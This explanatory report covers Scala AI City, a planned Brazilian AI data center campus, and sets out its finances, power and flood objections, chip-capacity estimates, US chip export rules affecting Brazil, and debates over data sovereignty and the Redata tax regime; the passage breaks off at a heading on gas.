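# Scala AI City: a planned Brazilian data center campus, US chip export rules and the governance of AI compute

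## The planned campus: power, money, tenants and scale

Scala AI City is a data center campus that the Brazilian company Scala Data Centers plans to build in Eldorado do Sul, a town of 39,000 people just west of Porto Alegre, the capital of Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state. Scala announced the project in September 2024 with a first phase of 54 megawatts (MW) and the potential to eventually reach 4,750 MW. According to S&P Global's *Brazil leads Latin America in data center growth on renewable energy* (2026), Brazil had 706 MW of data center capacity in August 2026, so the full campus would have nearly seven times as much. By September 2026 Scala had land, a favorable zoning law and permission to connect to the national high-voltage grid, but it had not named a tenant.

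People who study AI policy care about such a site because it would house compute, their word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models and for the chips that supply it. Compute is bulky and expensive and uses a lot of electricity, so a government can in principle find it, tax it, license it or turn it away. Which government could do that in Eldorado do Sul, and to whom, depends first on who owns what on the site.

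### Landlord and tenant

A data center is a building that houses computers and keeps them powered, cool and connected. A campus is a group of these buildings on one site with a shared power connection. Most computers in an AI campus contain accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100.

The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts because electricity usually sets the limit. A figure in megawatts can refer either to IT load, the power that reaches the computers, or to the total power drawn from the grid, which also covers cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of total power to IT load is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). In its launch announcement, Scala Data Centers (2024) promised a PUE of at most 1.2, so 54 MW of IT load would draw up to about 65 MW from the grid.

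Scala's business is colocation, in which the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant installs its own computers. *Relatório Final da Subcomissão dos Data Centers* (2026), the final report of a subcommittee of the Assembleia Legislativa do Rio Grande do Sul, the state legislature, lists the Eldorado do Sul project under both colocation and "hyperscale". Both labels fit because Scala would be the landlord and its customers would be hyperscalers, very large cloud or internet companies such as Microsoft or ByteDance that rent or build data centers at scale.

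Under such a lease, the tenant normally buys the accelerators, decides what runs on them and removes them when the lease ends. Scala would control physical access, cooling and power. The subcommittee compares data centers to shopping malls and the cloud services inside them to the stores. In another model, hosting, the data center company also owns the servers and rents out computing capacity, but Scala uses the term colocation in its announcements. The license requirements that the US government placed on chip exports to Brazil in November 2026 therefore affect a tenant's purchases first.

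### Scala's finances and the SoftBank purchase

Scala is small relative to its plans. It had 102 MW in ten Brazilian data centers in 2025, according to a Repórter Brasil article that Brasil de Fato republished. For 2024, TTR Data's *Scala planning to invest USD 3.5bn by 2027 to launch data centers* reports revenue of about €104 million, operating earnings before depreciation of €38 million and net debt of €601 million, nearly sixteen times those earnings. That ratio is less alarming than it would be elsewhere because Scala's newest buildings have yet to earn rent. Still, the first phase in Eldorado do Sul alone would cost more than four times its 2024 revenue. Scala therefore needs outside financing, and lenders usually want to see a lease from a strong tenant before they provide it.

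Scala is backed by DigitalBridge, a US investment manager with about US$108 billion of digital infrastructure under management. SoftBank Group, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to buy DigitalBridge in December 2025 and completed the purchase on 30 September 2026 (Telecompaper, *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge*, 2026). The price was US$3.1 billion, according to both Telecompaper and Baldock (*SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge*, 2026). The US$4 billion in SoftBank Group's original announcement includes debt.

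DigitalBridge keeps its own management. Its chief executive, Marc Ganzi, explained the arrangement in a Financial Times interview covered in 凤凰网's *英媒：孙正义AI雄心超出软银承受能力，拿什么控制“三层蛋糕”？* (2026). The ambitions of SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, are too large for SoftBank's balance sheet, so DigitalBridge will raise money from outside institutions for data centers and power, with SoftBank as the anchor investor in its future funds. Ganzi said Son wants to control three layers: AI models through SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, chips through the designer Arm, and power and buildings through DigitalBridge.

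Scala thus indirectly belongs to the same group as SoftBank, a major shareholder in OpenAI, which is one of the few companies that could fill a gigawatt campus. So far this is only an ownership link. SoftBank's finances are also stretched. It launched one of the largest junk-bond issues on record to pay for its OpenAI investment, and SB Energy, its subsidiary that builds data centers for OpenAI, slowed its preparations for a stock market listing. The Eldorado do Sul campus would have to compete with the OpenAI investment and SB Energy for money.

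### What Scala has committed and what officials have approved

Scala and the state government signed a letter of intent on 11 September 2024. Scala committed only to the R$3 billion (about US$500 million) first phase, as BNamericas' *Scala unveils plans to create US$50bn datacenter complex in Brazil's south* pointed out. The larger figures vary. Scala spoke of US$50 billion, or US$120 billion over two decades including third-party spending on energy and other items, while Governor Eduardo Leite spoke of US$90 billion at the signing. By May 2026 the first phase was still 54 MW, but Scala's estimate of what Eldorado do Sul could attract had reached US$300 billion, according to an interview mentioned in TeleSíntese's *Eletronet será primeira provedora de conectividade da Scala AI City* (2026).

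Sources disagree on the size of the site. TeleSíntese and Brasil de Fato give about 535 hectares. The legislature's subcommittee gives about 700, some of them in the neighboring municipality of Charqueadas, and a 2025 Scala release gives 1,000. The first phase would take up about 70 hectares.

The town council then passed Municipal Law 5.949, which the mayor signed on 18 December 2024. The law extended the urban perimeter to include the site and simplified procedures for data centers, but it did not license the campus. Scala Data Centers' *Mayor of Eldorado do Sul, Brazil, Approves Law Enabling the Construction* (2024) listed licenses and authorizations at several levels of government among the remaining steps.

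The gap between Scala's announcements and the official documents is widest on the grid connection. In a press release of 14 May 2025, *Scala AI City* (Scala Data Centers, 2025), the company said that the Ministry of Mines and Energy had "authorized the 5 GW ramp-up connection" of the campus. The ministry had done less, according to *Scala pode elevar em quase 50% consumo de energia do RS* (Queiroz, 2026). Its ordinance recognized that Scala's proposed connection met the lowest-overall-cost criterion and fitted grid expansion plans over a horizon of at least five years. It put the campus's demand at 1.8 GW by 2033 and mentioned 5 GW as a later possibility that would require new studies by the state energy-planning company, the Empresa de Pesquisa Energética (EPE). Access still depended on the grid operator and the electricity regulator, Aneel.

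In an order of 3 September 2026, Aneel allowed Scala to cut into the 525-kilovolt Guaíba transmission line and route it through a new substation of its own. This would connect the campus directly to the backbone of the national grid, bypassing the local distribution network. The right to connect is the most solid thing the project has obtained, but Scala has yet to build the substation.

Scala and EPE differ on what else the grid needs. Scala told the subcommittee that the campus would need no new transmission works because a nearby substation, Guaíba III, could carry up to 5 GW. It said this capacity had been idle since plans for a large car factory fell through. EPE, however, is studying which lines to reinforce. It counts about 5 GW of data center projects in the state, but has left them out of some of its planning balances because it is unclear how many will sign contracts. In critical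 scenarios, EPE finds that the southern region may have to import 17 to 18 GW from the rest of the country by 2033 to 2035, partly because of dry years and partly because of data centers.

Queiroz also works out what 1.8 GW means as energy:

1.8 GW × 8,760 hours in a year = 15,768 gigawatt-hours, or about 15.8 terawatt-hours (TWh).

That is almost half of what Rio Grande do Sul uses in a year. At 5 GW, the same calculation gives 43.8 TWh, more than the whole state uses. Both figures are upper bounds, as Queiroz says, because a data center does not run at its full permitted power all year. Developers request a connection that covers peak demand. The 1.8 GW is also a target for 2033, which the campus would approach in stages if it attracts tenants. The first phase, running at 65 MW around the clock, would use about 0.6 TWh a year, under 2 percent of the state's consumption.

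### Objections on power, water and floods

Local critics have mostly argued about the large version of the project because politicians advertise that version. Brasil de Fato compared its 4.75 GW with the 3.7 GW of Jirau, an Amazonian dam that is the country's fourth-largest hydroelectric plant. Scala replied that the campus would not affect supply in the town or its neighbors, and that all its energy would be renewable and certified. It did not say where the energy would come from. Certification also does not show whether the lines can carry enough power to the site in a dry year, which is EPE's concern.

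Scala says its cooling system would recirculate one initial charge of liquid and need no topping up, but it did not give the size of that charge. The subcommittee accepts that closed systems use far less water and made them one of its minimum conditions for data centers in the state, but it adds that they usually need more electricity. Scala also counts on the mild southern climate to keep cooling costs down. But Porto Alegre broke two heat records in February 2025, and 307 municipalities in the state declared drought emergencies that year.

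Floods in May 2024 covered the entire urban area of Eldorado do Sul and drove about 32,000 people from their homes. Critics and the company agree that the future campus site stayed dry. But dry ground alone does not keep a data center running when the city around it is flooded. Scala's existing site in Porto Alegre was out of service for 68 days, BNamericas reported.

A complaint about procedure underlies all three objections. The municipal law provides for "simplified and self-declared" licensing, and as of 2025 neither Brazil nor the state had environmental licensing rules written for data centers. The hydrologist Iporã Brito Possantti argued that if a developer skips impact studies, society pays for the repairs later. Scala replied that it complies with every legal requirement, which is less reassuring than it sounds because the requirements are so limited.

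### Construction and the search for a tenant

In April 2025 excavators were pulling up eucalyptus trees on the site, and a machine operator told Brasil de Fato that the crew had to finish by the end of the month so the land could go to its new owner. Later reports describe contracts and permits but no buildings. Data Center Map's directory entry, *Scala AI City*, lists the campus as "Planned". In July 2026 TeleSíntese reported that Eletronet, a fiber network operator, would install the first connection point for "future" customers. In September, Queiroz still wrote of a projected complex and a future substation.

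None of these accounts names a tenant. Scala's advertising leans toward American demand, promising a signal delay of under 80 milliseconds to North America and citing power shortages in the United States. But according to Dialogue Earth's *‘AI for whom?’*, Brazil's government has looked to both the US and China. Then finance minister Fernando Haddad pitched the country to technology investors in the US, while the communications minister visited investors in Beijing and other Chinese cities. A domestic customer is also possible. New Energy Events' *Brazil partners with Scala Data Centers to build sovereign AI infrastructure* describes a partnership that would reserve power capacity for Brazilian AI computing, but doesn't tie it to Eldorado do Sul.

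The Pecém campus, in the northeastern state of Ceará, found a tenant early. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced in December 2025 that it would invest up to R$200 billion there by 2035. Omnia, the Brazilian operator developing the site, signed a US$2 billion deal in May 2026 for an initial 300 MW of wind power, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Pecém also faces opposition, including from Indigenous leaders who fear for their water and electricity. Scala has started with land and grid access rather than a tenant, and is betting that scarce power will attract one.

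### How many chips 54 megawatts would hold

Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts and a server with eight of them at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or nearly 1.3 kW per accelerator including the server's processors, memory and fans. Networking and storage raise this to roughly 1.4 kW. At that rate, 54 MW of IT load could power about 39,000 accelerators. This is a rough estimate, accurate to within perhaps a fifth.

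The computing power that a given number of megawatts can support depends on the chips used. Scala says its design allows for racks of more than 150 kW, and 54 MW would power 360 racks of 150 kW. Nvidia sells its Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's, in racks of 72 accelerators, so the first phase would hold about 26,000 of them. That is a third fewer chips than with H100s, but each does about two and a half times as many operations per second, so their combined computing power would equal that of about 65,000 H100s.

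Scala has described the headline figure of 4.75 GW as IT capacity, but Ricardo Soares, an environmental scientist whom Brasil de Fato interviewed, reads it as the whole complex's peak electricity demand. Soares's reading fits the arithmetic better, because with a PUE of 1.2, an IT load of 4.75 GW would need 5.7 GW from the grid, more than the hoped-for 5 GW connection. At that PUE, a 5 GW connection would support about 4.2 GW of IT load, or about three million H100s.

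### The campus beside others

The research group Epoch AI estimates the power use of the world's largest AI data centers. The table's US and Malaysian rows use Epoch's data of 18 November 2026, as republished in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026). Those figures cover whole sites, including cooling. For Rio de Janeiro, the table uses company-wide figures for Elea, the developer of Rio AI City, from Oladimeji's *I Squared Capital Buys Brazil-Based Elea* (2026).

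| Campus | Owner or developer | Operating (MW) | Planned or announced (MW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 2,310 by March 2028 | AIAIAI.FYI |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 2,065 by February 2027 | AIAIAI.FYI |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,154 by November 2026 | AIAIAI.FYI |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 | 662 by October 2026 | AIAIAI.FYI |
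| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 2,715 by May 2028 | AIAIAI.FYI |
| Pecém, Ceará | Omnia, for ByteDance | none reported | 300 (first power contract) | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
| Rio AI City, Rio de Janeiro | Elea | no separate figure | over 1,000 across all Elea sites | Oladimeji |
| Scala AI City | Scala | none reported | 54 of IT load; 1,800 by 2033; 4,750 potential | TeleSíntese, Queiroz |

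Only one site in the table has more than a gigawatt in operation, and it belongs to the richest kind of owner. Abilene's target date had already passed when Epoch updated its data, yet the site stood at 71 percent of its target, as did the two Malaysian sites on the list. Delays are unlikely to have left all three at the same percentage, so the operating and planned columns may not measure quite the same thing. The closest match in the Gulf to Scala's ambition is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Like Scala's, that figure began as an announcement, made by the United Arab Emirates and the United States in May 2025.

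Even in the United States, announcements have lately been a poor guide to what gets built. The research firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large US projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to a Financial Times article published in Brazil by Folha de S.Paulo as *Investimentos de US$ 10 tri em data centers nos EUA enfrentam atrasos* (2026). Analysts at Bernstein judged only about 35 percent of planned US projects viable. That estimate doesn't apply to Brazil, where the grid and politics differ, but borrowing costs affect projects in both countries, and in October 2026 investors marked down the debt of companies that build for AI tenants.

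The same article shows that delays can be expensive for landlords, because tenants often have the right to end their leases if a building is late. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner, agreed to cover the first US$359 million of cost overruns at a site in Texas in exchange for more time. That amount is about three times Scala's revenue in 2024.

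## US chip export rules and what they mean for Brazil

Any tenant of Scala AI City would have to import its accelerators and would mostly want American designs. The US government claims authority over these chips even after they leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, can require a license to ship them from the United States, ship them between two other countries, or transfer them within one foreign country.

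US chip export rules hardly affected Brazil until 2025. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control AI chips in October 2022, mainly to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. In 2023 it extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. A Brazilian company could still order Nvidia H100s without a license.

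### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. It required a license to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country. It also required a license to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

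BIS then divided countries into three groups by risk. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, were largely exempt. BIS was likely to refuse exports to countries under an arms embargo, including China. Brazil was in the large middle group, along with India, Israel and Poland.

For this middle group, BIS set limits in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of chip speed. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

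A company in Brazil could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, under an exception for small orders. That is about 1,700 H100s, which would draw about 2.4 MW. Larger orders needed a license and counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, which all ordinary buyers in the country shared. According to the White House's fact sheet on the rule, a government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could have doubled its country's allocation.

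Data center operators that passed a US security review could obtain more chips as "validated end users". A company from the United States or one of the eighteen allies could obtain universal status, which let it build in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the US and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. US companies also had to keep at least half in the US. A company from elsewhere, including Brazil, could apply for national status, which the White House said would allow it the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

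### The cap and the campus

In H100s, Brazil's allocation comes to:

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per chip = 50,000 chips.

The first phase in Eldorado do Sul, with 54 MW and roughly 39,000 H100s, would have used 78 percent of Brazil's three-year allocation. With Blackwell chips, the same 54 MW would have supported the equivalent of 65,000 H100s, or 130 percent of the allocation.

At a PUE of 1.2, the 1.8 GW stage would leave 1.5 GW for the computers, enough for about 1.07 million H100s. Those chips would total 17 billion TPP, or 21 times the allocation. The comparison is slightly unfair because the allocation ran only to 2027, while Scala's date for 1.8 GW is 2033. BIS would have had to set new limits in between, and chips get faster every year.

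Only the approved operators could have filled the campus's larger 1.8 GW stage. A US hyperscaler would have needed about 560,000 H100s worldwide to put 39,000 in Brazil under the 7 percent limit, and the largest had that many by 2025. No hyperscaler had the roughly 15 million it would have needed to fill 1.8 GW on its own. An operator with national status could have installed up to 320,000 H100s, or about 450 MW of IT load. Four such operators could have filled the stage together if BIS had approved them all.

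### The arguments over the Diffusion Rule

BIS based its case on the large clusters of chips needed to train advanced AI models. Chips are physical goods, so exporters can count them. The agency pointed to reports of Chinese companies using subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips that they could not buy at home. It wanted the largest clusters built where chips were least likely to be stolen or diverted (passed on by a buyer to someone who could not have bought them).

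A quota limits the damage even when checks on individual buyers fail. If every ordinary buyer with a license turned out to be a front company, their orders would give China at most 50,000 chips. Small orders did not count against the quota, however, so each additional front company could have brought in another 1,700 H100s a year. The quota would also have limited honest buyers with larger orders. BIS accepted that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless vetted foreign companies could obtain chips in large quantities, and it relied on validated operators to meet that need.

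In comments filed in April 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip makers' trade group, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and warned that it would undermine US leadership (SIA, 2025). BIS had said that the vast majority of AI technology would be unaffected, but SIA replied that the quotas covered mainstream products regardless of their use, including older chips and some consumer hardware.

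Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the second tier would doubt they could rely on American supply and would turn to China. In the short run, China had little to sell them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. That equals four national allocations, and Chinese customers wanted most of the chips. Smith's argument is stronger over ten years, the period in which a country like Brazil would choose whose technology to build on.

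### Eighteen months on the books

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It criticized the rule for burdening American companies and treating dozens of friendly countries as second-class.

Despite the announcement, the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear throughout this period which parts still applied, because some of them had put earlier BIS guidance into law. On paper, a Brazilian importer still needed a license, but BIS had promised not to require one.

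The administration withdrew a draft global rule in March 2026. On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a legal decision, but its decisions cannot repeal a regulation. On 19 November 2026 BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept worldwide US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The same document ended the old license requirement for Brazil and imposed a new one.

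### The November 2026 rule

The new rule is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Unusually, it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (A recent executive order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was facing growing criticism for his handling of chip controls on China, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026).

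Two US export controls matter to Scala. The first depends on where chips go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within one of these countries. The commerce secretary can add more countries. This rule excludes chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly and list the equipment, its processing power, the quantities and the recipients, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026).

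*Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (Lucas, 2026) reports that BIS will review everyone else's applications case by case in light of US national security interests. There is no quota, and Brazilian buyers have no quantity they can count on, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have given them one.

The second control applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS will review these applications case by case as well. The control closes a gap that BIS had left. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export.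 A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in a third country.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, or some four racks of Blackwell chips. They would draw about 1 MW, a fiftieth of the power of Scala's first phase. BIS adds together data centers that share their workloads over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites. The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center that began with Brazilian customers later provides that much computing power to a Chinese customer, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a license.

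BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos a user sees, because it considers them less of a security threat.

Both controls took effect on 19 November 2026, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of these earlier deals contestable, which is understandable given the agency's 2009 and 2014 opinions.

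### Three possible tenants

The rule treats American, Brazilian and Chinese customers very differently.

A US hyperscaler would have the easiest time. It could fill the first phase with its own chips without a license for Brazil, as long as BIS received the monthly reports. It would be freer than under the Diffusion Rule, because the 7 percent limit is gone and the new rule does not cap how much it may build in Eldorado do Sul. It would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer there.

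A Brazilian cloud company would need a license for the same chips in the same building. Queiroz stresses that this is not an embargo, and BIS may well approve most applications. But a landlord needs a tenant that can commit to a date, which a company waiting for a license can't do. Lenders will probably ask to see the license before they finance the building. The company could avoid the problem by renting computing power from an American provider in Brazil, but the provider would then own the machines. Public buyers face the same requirement. The federal government plans to spend about R$1 billion on computing for AI at its national scientific computing laboratory, and Queiroz expects it may need US licenses for thousands of accelerators.

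A Chinese company that wanted to install its own American chips at Scala AI City already needed a license before November, because the 2023 controls apply based on where a company is headquartered. It has now also lost the option of renting them from someone else. Under the recommender exemption, ByteDance could still rent accelerators to choose videos for TikTok users, but it would need a license to train a language model on them above the limit. The same accelerators can do both jobs, so an outsider could not tell from the hardware which one ByteDance was doing.

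Chinese-made accelerators would also carry legal risks. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

As long as Scala only leases space, its tenants buy the servers. If it moved into hosting and bought servers itself, it would have to show that its parent company is American to avoid the license requirement. It might once have cited DigitalBridge, but that argument is much harder to make now that SoftBank's purchase has put a Tokyo company at the top of the group.

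### Why Brazil is on the list

BIS describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the rule's summary and calls the risk "unacceptable" a few pages later, but gives no evidence about Brazil with either description. Queiroz found no Brazilian company named and no case of diversion in the country, and regards the listing as preventive. In *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), Bureaucracy Times criticizes the same lack of evidence for all five countries and asks how much additional licensing will achieve compared with better enforcement of the old controls.

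In Singapore's case, there is at least a publicly known investigation into Megaspeed, a company that US officials suspect of breaking chip export rules. For Brazil, the most likely explanation is a data center under construction at the port of Pecém, where ByteDance is to be the tenant, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also uses ByteDance's project to explain Washington's aims.

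This is plausible but incomplete. The controls on Chinese companies would cover ByteDance in Pecém even if Brazil were not on the list, but they depend on what the exporter knows about the final user. The license requirement for Brazil applies regardless, so BIS can review an order from a Brazilian operator even when the seller doesn't know who will rent the machines. If that is the requirement's purpose, it covers Scala too, because Scala is preparing a very large site and has not yet named a tenant.

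Others think the listing was politically motivated. In *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (Galão, 2026), Igor Lucena, an economist at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, says it reflects American displeasure over Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and its government's criticism of Trump. He thinks it could be one of the harshest sanctions the United States has imposed on Brazil. The timing gives his explanation some support, since relations were already poor and Washington was also putting pressure on Brazilian farm exports. But it does not explain why the other four countries were listed, and "sanction" is a strong word for a license requirement when nobody yet knows how many applications BIS will refuse. Even for China, BIS reviews exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor, case by case under a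 rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026). One condition is that China and Macau together receive no more than half as many of a given chip as US customers do.

Brazilian software companies worry most about competition. Lucas reports that their association, ABES, warned on 17 November that the rule could raise costs, discourage investment in data centers and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against American ones. The competition objection is the strongest of the Brazilian objections because the unequal treatment is written into the rule, regardless of how BIS handles applications.

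ABES wants government and industry to take the matter up with Washington together. On the same day, the industry minister, Márcio Elias Rosa, and the management minister, Esther Dweck, were still working out the economic effects for the government, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and even tighter chip controls.

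## The dispute over where AI computing should be located

Brazilian politicians and data center companies often defend new campuses on grounds of sovereignty. But having the computers in Brazil gives the country only part of the control that sovereignty implies, because a company in Eldorado do Sul may still need the US government's permission for its next batch of accelerators.

### What sovereignty can mean

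Data sovereignty is a state's ability to apply its own law to data and to keep access to the systems that process it. In debates about data centers, people use the term for four things: where the data is stored, which country's law applies to the company operating the computers, who owns the chips, and who can cut off the supply of chips, software or services.

Location was the first of the four to receive attention. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that some of the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty concerned controlling data flows within and between territories, much as states control their physical borders. Location is also the easiest to check, but knowing it reveals little about the other three.

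Suppose a US cloud company leased the first phase of Scala AI City and sold computing services to Brazilian hospitals. The patient records would be stored in Brazil, and Brazilian data protection law would apply to them. But Brazil would have little control over anything else. The cloud company would own the accelerators, could suspend a hospital's account and would also have to obey US law, and the US government could stop the supply of new chips.

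The most relevant US law is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the act does not oblige providers to decrypt anything. A hospital could therefore protect stored records by keeping the encryption keys itself, but this helps less with AI because a model ordinarily has to work on decrypted data.

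In a colocation building, such an order would go to the tenant, because Scala cannot access the data on a tenant's servers. The act would probably not apply to a Brazilian cloud company in the same building if it had no US business. That company would own its chips but would need a US license to buy more. A Chinese tenant would be subject to Chinese law, which also compels companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

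Brazil makes a similar claim. Its 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, applies Brazilian law to data that companies collect in Brazil, even if they store it elsewhere. Moving servers to Brazil therefore mainly makes Brazilian jurisdiction easier to enforce, because a court can send officers to a building in Eldorado do Sul.

Technology companies now sell sovereignty as a product. According to Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI", and a country that agrees will probably buy its chips from Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI sell under this label. The products can increase domestic control over computers and data, but they often change how a country depends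 on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence.

### The Brazilian case for local capacity

About 60 percent of Brazil's data processing takes place abroad, according to an estimate that Bruno Porto of the property consultancy JLL gave S&P Global. The figure covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Demand for data center space inside the country also looks real, because only 4 percent of existing capacity is vacant and customers have committed to 56 percent of the 660 MW under construction.

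Luciano Fialho, a senior vice-president at Scala, made the political argument in a Folha de S.Paulo interview, *Brasil perde investimentos bilionários em data centers por falta de política*, published in November 2026. He said that the United States processes Brazil's data and that Brazil's deficit in digital services reached US$8 billion in 2025. His example of what is at stake was São Paulo's traffic lights, which he said AI operates. Fialho wasn't sure that "sovereignty" was the right word and preferred "digital autonomy". He argued that data located in Brazil is under Brazilian jurisdiction.

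Scala has a commercial interest in this argument because it rents out the buildings. The argument is also weaker if the tenant in Eldorado do Sul is a US company, since Brazilian customers would still be paying a US company for computing. Part of the money would stay in Brazil as rent, wages, taxes and electricity bills, but the tenant would have to import the chips. At roughly US$30,000 each, the 39,000 H100s that would fill the first phase would cost about US$1.2 billion, equal to 15 percent of the 2025 deficit.

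The government shares Fialho's concern. It believes heavy dependence on foreign data centers puts national sovereignty at risk, limits the performance of digital services and hurts the trade balance, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Lula sanciona incentivo fiscal de R$ 5 bilhões para data centers* (2026). It hopes to reduce that dependence by at least 10 percent, mainly through a tax regime called Redata.

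### Redata, step by step

Brazil taxes imported computer equipment heavily. CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy think tank, cites a Finance Ministry estimate that running a data center costs 30 percent more in Brazil than abroad, mostly because of these taxes.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created Redata in September 2025 by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress passes it within about four months of sitting time. Congress let it lapse, and the lower house passed a replacement bill in February 2026. The Senate received the bill on 25 February but did not approve it until 1 September (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026*). Folha de S.Paulo credits gas industry lobbying and Lula's reconciliation with the Senate president, Davi Alcolumbre, for getting the bill moving. Lula signed it on 15 September as Law 15.504.

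The law suspends four federal taxes on computer equipment for data centers: PIS and Cofins, both levies on revenue; IPI, a tax on manufactured goods; and import duty, which is suspended only for products with no Brazilian equivalent. In the 2025 version, according to the Senado Federal's *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória*, the suspension became a permanent zero rate once the company had met its commitments and recorded the equipment as its own fixed assets. A company that broke its commitments had to pay the suspended taxes with interest and a fine. If the new regulations keep the ownership condition, a tenant at Scala AI City would have to qualify for the relief itself, as the owner of the servers.

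BMA's *Redata* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, lists what companies must do in return. The right-hand column shows what the main conditions would mean for the 54 MW first phase, assuming it runs at full power all year and its accelerators cost US$1.2 billion.

| Condition | Requirement | First phase in Eldorado do Sul |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic market | At least 10% of the computing services installed with the tax relief | 5.4 MW, or about 3,900 H100s |
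| Electricity | All from "renewable or low-emission" sources | About 0.6 TWh a year |
| Water | At most 0.05 liters per kilowatt-hour | About 24 million liters a year |
| Research and development | 2% of the value of the equipment bought with the relief | About US$24 million |

The domestic share requirement is weaker than it appears, because an operator can instead invest a further 10 percent of the equipment's value in Brazilian research and development, which in this example would be US$120 million. The requirement also applies to customers, not owners, so a US cloud company could meet it by selling a tenth of its services to Brazilians. None of the conditions that BMA lists for Redata concerns ownership. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act goes further. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers in the act, with different standards of European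 ownership and localization depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

Redata also favors Scala's competitors in the north. It lowers the domestic share and the research commitment by a fifth in the North, Northeast and Center-West regions. ByteDance's data center in Pecém would therefore have to reserve 8 percent for the domestic market, while a tenant in Eldorado do Sul would have to reserve 10 percent.

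### The dispute over gas

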